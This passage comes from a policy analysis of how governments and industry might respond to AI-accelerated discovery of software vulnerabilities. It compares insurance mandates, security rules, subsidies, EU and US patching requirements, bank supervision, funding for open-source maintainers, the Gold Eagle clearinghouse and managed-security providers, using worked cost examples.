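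The policy would be expensive. Even after Firm B had spent $83,000, the premium would have to be at least $212,000 a year to cover expected claims, and Firm B is worth $2 million. Requiring this coverage could close small firms whose services are worth more than the harm they risk. A lower limit would reduce the premium but leave more of the harm uninsured. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey in which 36% of small and medium-sized British firms already called the cost of insurance prohibitive.

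Accurate pricing also matters more when insurance is compulsory, because firms can no longer respond to a bad price by going without cover. Small firms are hard to price accurately, as American workers' compensation insurance shows. Most employers must buy it, and insurers adjust a large employer's premium for its own injury record. A small employer has too few injuries for its record to mean much, so it mostly pays its industry's rate. Breaches are even rarer than injuries, so an insurer would have to price a small firm by inspecting its defences, yet the trend is towards asking firms for less information. The broker Howden, for example, offers online quotes to firms with revenue up to $250 million based on four facts, supplemented by data it gathers remotely. That data may reveal an unpatched server, but not whether anyone will respond to an alert.

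A narrower rule would avoid much of this burden. It could apply only to firms whose failures do the most harm to others, such as payment companies, makers of widely used software, and contractors that run many clients' computers. These firms are few enough for insurers to inspect each one properly. Some customers already require insurance by contract, and 24% of Delinea's respondents said they bought cover partly because a partner or customer demanded it. But liability insurance pays only what the firm legally owes, so the liability gap would remain.

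Compulsory cover would leave insurers more exposed to events that hit many policyholders at once, so a government might have to provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a certain level. Since 2002, the United States has had a scheme to share insurers' losses from attacks that the government certifies as terrorism, but this would leave out most cybercrime. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy promised to assess whether a federal backstop for catastrophic cyber losses was needed.

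In the example of 1,000 firms that all suffer a loss together, a government backstop for total losses above $100 million would reduce the cost of keeping money available from $50,000 to $5,000 per firm. But the insurer would then pay only a tenth of the loss if a shared AI tool failed everywhere at once, so it would have much less reason to pay for variety in its customers' AI tools. The government could reduce this moral hazard by charging insurers more for the backstop when many of their customers depend on the same model.

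American nuclear reactor operators must buy private insurance and also contribute to the cost of a serious accident at any other operator's plant, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. Sharing costs this way is easier among a few dozen closely regulated operators than among millions of businesses. It might suit large cloud and payment companies. They would share the cost if a defensive model they all used failed, so they could insist that their peers use different ones.

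## Would security rules, subsidies or shared services do more?

American nuclear operators share the cost of accidents, but a regulator also sets detailed safety rules for their plants. Governments can set security rules for firms in the same way. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules work better than liability when victims are unlikely to win a lawsuit, when the firm couldn't pay for the harm it causes, or when the regulator understands the risk better than the firm does.

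All three conditions are common in cyber security. Victims can rarely trace a fraud to one breach, firms like Firm B could not pay for all the harm they cause, and a small firm or its insurer may have too little data to estimate the risk.

Rules work badly when firms differ in ways the regulator cannot see. Requiring Firm B to spend $83,000 on security, the amount that minimizes total expected costs, would cut those costs by about $34,000. The same rule would waste about $54,000 at an otherwise identical firm whose breaches harmed nobody else. If the regulator can't tell the two kinds of firm apart, the rule does more good than harm only if at least 61% of firms are like Firm B.

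A subsidy of about $54,000 would lead Firm B to spend the same amount voluntarily, and would save others about $88,000 in expected losses. Subsidies have the greatest advantage when nearly all the benefit goes to others, as with open-source code. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library would probably stop if they faced fines or lawsuits, and has no insurance premium to reduce.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's product rules

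The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is already in force, and the Act's product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of software and connected devices will then have to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also test their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a maker with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €250 million even if no customer could prove a loss.

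The support period gives makers a reason to scan for flaws early. If a company sells a camera in 2028 and a new AI model reveals a flaw in it in 2031, the company must still supply a fix. Finding the flaw before the sale would usually be cheaper.

The Act also addresses some of the reasons operators delay patches. Where technically feasible, makers must issue security updates separately from new features, so operators can fix a vulnerability without accepting other changes that might break something. Where suitable, products must install security updates automatically unless the user turns this off.

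Because the Act bans "known" vulnerabilities, a maker could benefit from not looking for them. The duty to test should prevent this, but most makers will assess their own products, and the Act doesn't define how much testing is enough. The product rules also don't apply to most products sold before the deadline unless the maker substantially modifies them, so a clinic with ten-year-old software may gain nothing until it replaces that software.

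### Patching deadlines

The Act does not require operators to install patches, but American federal agencies have had deadlines for patching some flaws since 2015. A 2021 order from CISA set deadlines for every flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, usually two weeks after the flaw was listed. Agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

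CISA said in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines. The deadlines probably explain only part of this, because the organisations in the Moody's report also fixed exploited flaws 20 days sooner than other flaws, and most of them had no such deadline. That leaves about 16 of the 36 days that could be due to the deadlines, although the comparison is rough because CISA used averages and Moody's used medians from a later period. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine says federal audits still find listed flaws unfixed after their deadlines.

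Publishing the list has not been enough to get organisations in general to fix the flaws on it. They fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days. CISA officials cited these Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

In June, CISA (2026) issued a stricter order, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. For each flaw, agencies must now consider whether the affected machine faces the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. If a flaw is dangerous in all four ways, the agency must fix it within three days and must also check whether an intruder has already used it. The new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026.

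The order also lets agencies put off some fixes. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the order does not address flaws that have no patch.

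FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, partly addresses that problem by letting cloud providers block the route to a flaw instead of fully repairing it, as long as attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or automate the attack. FedRAMP is also stricter than the 2021 order, because providers that do not follow its new rules will lose their certification after 7 March 2027. Following the rules would also protect any private customers that a provider serves from the same systems.

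### Require a result or a tool?

A patching deadline requires a result and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it. A rule could instead require a tool, such as an AI scanner. Suppose a firm has ten urgent flaws a year and takes 20 days to fix each one. Each day a flaw stays open adds 0.02 percentage points to the firm's yearly chance of a breach. A breach would cost the firm $1 million and others $3 million.

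| Rule | What the firm does | Yearly cost | Chance of a breach through these flaws | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes 20 days | $0 | 4% | $160,000 |
| Must have an AI scanner | Buys the cheapest one and ignores it | $10,000 | 4% | $160,000 |
| Must fix urgent flaws in three days | Uses AI to test and install patches | $60,000 | 0.6% | $24,000 |

The firm wouldn't spend the $60,000 voluntarily, because it would save itself only $34,000. If meeting the deadline with extra staff would cost $150,000, the deadline would lead it to choose AI. A firm that already patches within three days using ordinary automation would pay nothing more under the deadline, but the tool rule would still make it buy a scanner.

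A deadline can also lead organisations to use AI for basic record-keeping. Agencies can't meet the June order without knowing which of their machines can be reached from the internet. Murphy and Stone suggest that AI that lists devices automatically might have found the vulnerable server that Equifax overlooked.

Requiring a tool makes more sense when nobody can easily observe the result. A regulator can check how long a patch took, but not how many intrusions a firm failed to notice. New York's Department of Financial Services therefore requires the larger firms it regulates to run software that monitors their computers for suspicious activity, unless the firm's security chief approves an equally secure alternative in writing. This exception lets a firm switch when a better tool appears.

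### What supervisors asked of banks

Supervisors can also judge each bank separately instead of imposing one rule on very different firms. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, supervisors mostly asked banks to make repairs faster and plan better.

In May, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. It said firms should be able to fix more vulnerabilities, and faster, using automation "where appropriate", and should "consider" AI-enabled defences. The statement added no new expectations. New York's financial regulator recommended that firms reassess how quickly they deal with vulnerabilities and whether their alerts can keep up with AI-driven attacks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*. The recommendations weren't legal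 requirements, but Today's General Counsel's *NY Financial Regulator Issues New Cyber Threat Guidance on AI Risks* advises firms to treat them as a sign of what supervisors and enforcers will expect.

The European Central Bank (ECB) went further. In May, when euro area banks had no access to Mythos, the ECB's Frank Elderson said that this was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). In July, the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). The banks had until 31 October to submit plans covering both immediate and long-term measures, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026).

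Banks complained that supervision was taking up the time of the people who fix security flaws. Their lobby group AFME asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel a yearly questionnaire on computer risks. In its *Letter on AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the ECB postponed the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and promised to consider other changes case by case. Postponing the questionnaire is a sensible response to the banks' complaint, but delaying simulated attacks would be harder to justify because they are one of the few ways to see whether a bank's staff respond to alerts.

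The ECB's letter went only to large banks, but supervisors can also reach small ones. The OCC (2026), which supervises American national banks, reports on 961 banks, 695 of which have less than $1 billion in assets. It can also examine some of the companies that serve banks. If one company runs the computers of 200 small banks, examining that company may protect them more cheaply than inspecting each bank.

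### Free AI and paid maintainers

Open-source flaws show why some security work needs outside money. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected products. Few makers document the open-source code in their products, according to CyberScoop.

AI companies have mainly offered free use of their models. When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In February 2026, OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for cyber defence. In March, several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, provided $12.5 million in grants through the Open Source Security Foundation and Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on open-source software. Anthropic later partnered with Alpha-Omega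 to help maintainers process and sort bug reports.

Most of this help makes it cheaper to find flaws, but there are too few people to check and fix them. In November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had no known patch. If each took an engineer two days at $1,000 a day, fixing them all would cost about $9 million, roughly a quarter of the $35 million in credits that Anthropic offered in August. Some of the reports need no fix, and engineers new to a project might work more slowly. Even so, shifting some of the money from AI use to wages would probably remove more vulnerabilities. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already spends public money on maintaining important open-source software.

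Credits also run out. After that, Anthropic's launch terms price Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that it reads and $125 per million that it writes. If a weekly scan of a library read 50 million tokens and wrote two million, it would cost $1,500, or $78,000 a year. In the earlier example of a library with 1,000 users, one large user might pay for the scans. Without such a user, $78 a year from each user would cover them, but someone would have to collect the money. The scans would cost less if prices fell or if they covered only code that had changed.

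### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

A public body could organise some of this shared work. The US executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had begun taking in vulnerabilities.

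Suppose 20 firms' AI scanners find the same flaw and each firm reports it. If each report takes two hours to check, the maintainer spends 40 hours on one flaw. A clearinghouse could merge the reports, check the flaw once and send the maintainer a single confirmed report. Vulnerability-disclosure expert Katie Moussouris called this "real value if it is executed well" in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). She added that researchers around the world would keep sending reports directly to maintainers, which limits the saving.

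The most obvious weakness is funding. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reports go to a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which Moussouris thinks lacks the funding for enough analysts. If so, Gold Eagle could move the queue of reports from maintainers to the centre without shortening it.

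Firms also need to trust the clearinghouse with details of unpatched flaws, and holding those details would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. Two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how it would keep the reports confidential, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also from Wiley Rein, warned in early September that the law protecting firms from liability for sharing such information was due to expire at the end of the month.

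Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse because private companies already do this work well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have started similar projects. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, still thinks government has an important role in telling people about vulnerabilities and what to do about them. Gold Eagle could help most here, since a small water utility may not know that a flaw affects it. But CISA, the agency with the closest ties to such operators, was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

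### Defence from cloud and security providers

A firm that can't act on a warning needs someone to do the work for it, as cloud companies and managed-security providers already do for many small firms. These providers also choose which protections come as standard, and making a feature standard protects firms that would never have bought it. In 2023, intruders linked to China read American officials' email on Microsoft's cloud. The State Department noticed because it paid extra for detailed activity records, which customers on cheaper plans did not get. After criticism and talks with CISA, Microsoft gave more customers these records at no extra charge.

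Depending on a few providers creates a different danger, because one compromise can spread to many clients. Suppose 500 clinics each have a 10% yearly chance of a breach, so about 50 suffer one in a typical year. A shared provider halves this to 25, but has a 1% yearly chance of a compromise that spreads to all 500. The average falls to about 30 breaches a year, but in about one year in a hundred all 500 clinics are breached. If the provider's chance of a compromise were above about 5%, the clinics would suffer more breaches on average than without it. Regulators can inspect a few hundred providers far more easily than hundreds of thousands of clients, and the EU's NIS2 rules already cover many managed-security providers.

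Rules can also become outdated. CISA's two-week deadline from 2021 looked demanding until attackers started using AI to turn patches into exploits. CISA replaced it within five years, but changing the Cyber Resilience Act itself would require new EU legislation. The Act's general wording makes this less of a problem, because "effective" testing can come to include AI without an amendment. FedRAMP's new rules go further by requiring providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise.

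### Speed, cost and reach

| Measure | Speed | Who pays | Reach to trailing-edge organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act's product rules | Full effect from December 2027 | Makers, and customers through prices | Wide, but only as they replace old products |
| Federal patching deadlines | Six months from order to deadline | Agencies and their cloud providers | Mostly through shared cloud services |
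| Bank supervision | Weeks to months | Banks | Small banks, especially through their suppliers |
| Free AI credits | Almost immediate | AI companies, until the credits end | Indirect, through safer software |
| Paying maintainers | Months | Donors or taxpayers | Wide, if organisations install the patches |
| Gold Eagle | Launched in about six weeks | Existing federal budgets | Potentially wide, but limited by staff and trust |
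| Managed-security providers | Probably weeks for each client | Clients | Direct, for those that can afford the fee |

Trailing-edge organisations most need someone to install patches and respond to alerts, and only managed providers do that directly. Governments could set patching deadlines to make those providers work faster, and subsidise organisations that can't afford them. The June order is a step towards this, because it tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and services. But it came with no new money, and a rural hospital that receives a free scanner still has to pay someone to fix the flaws it finds.
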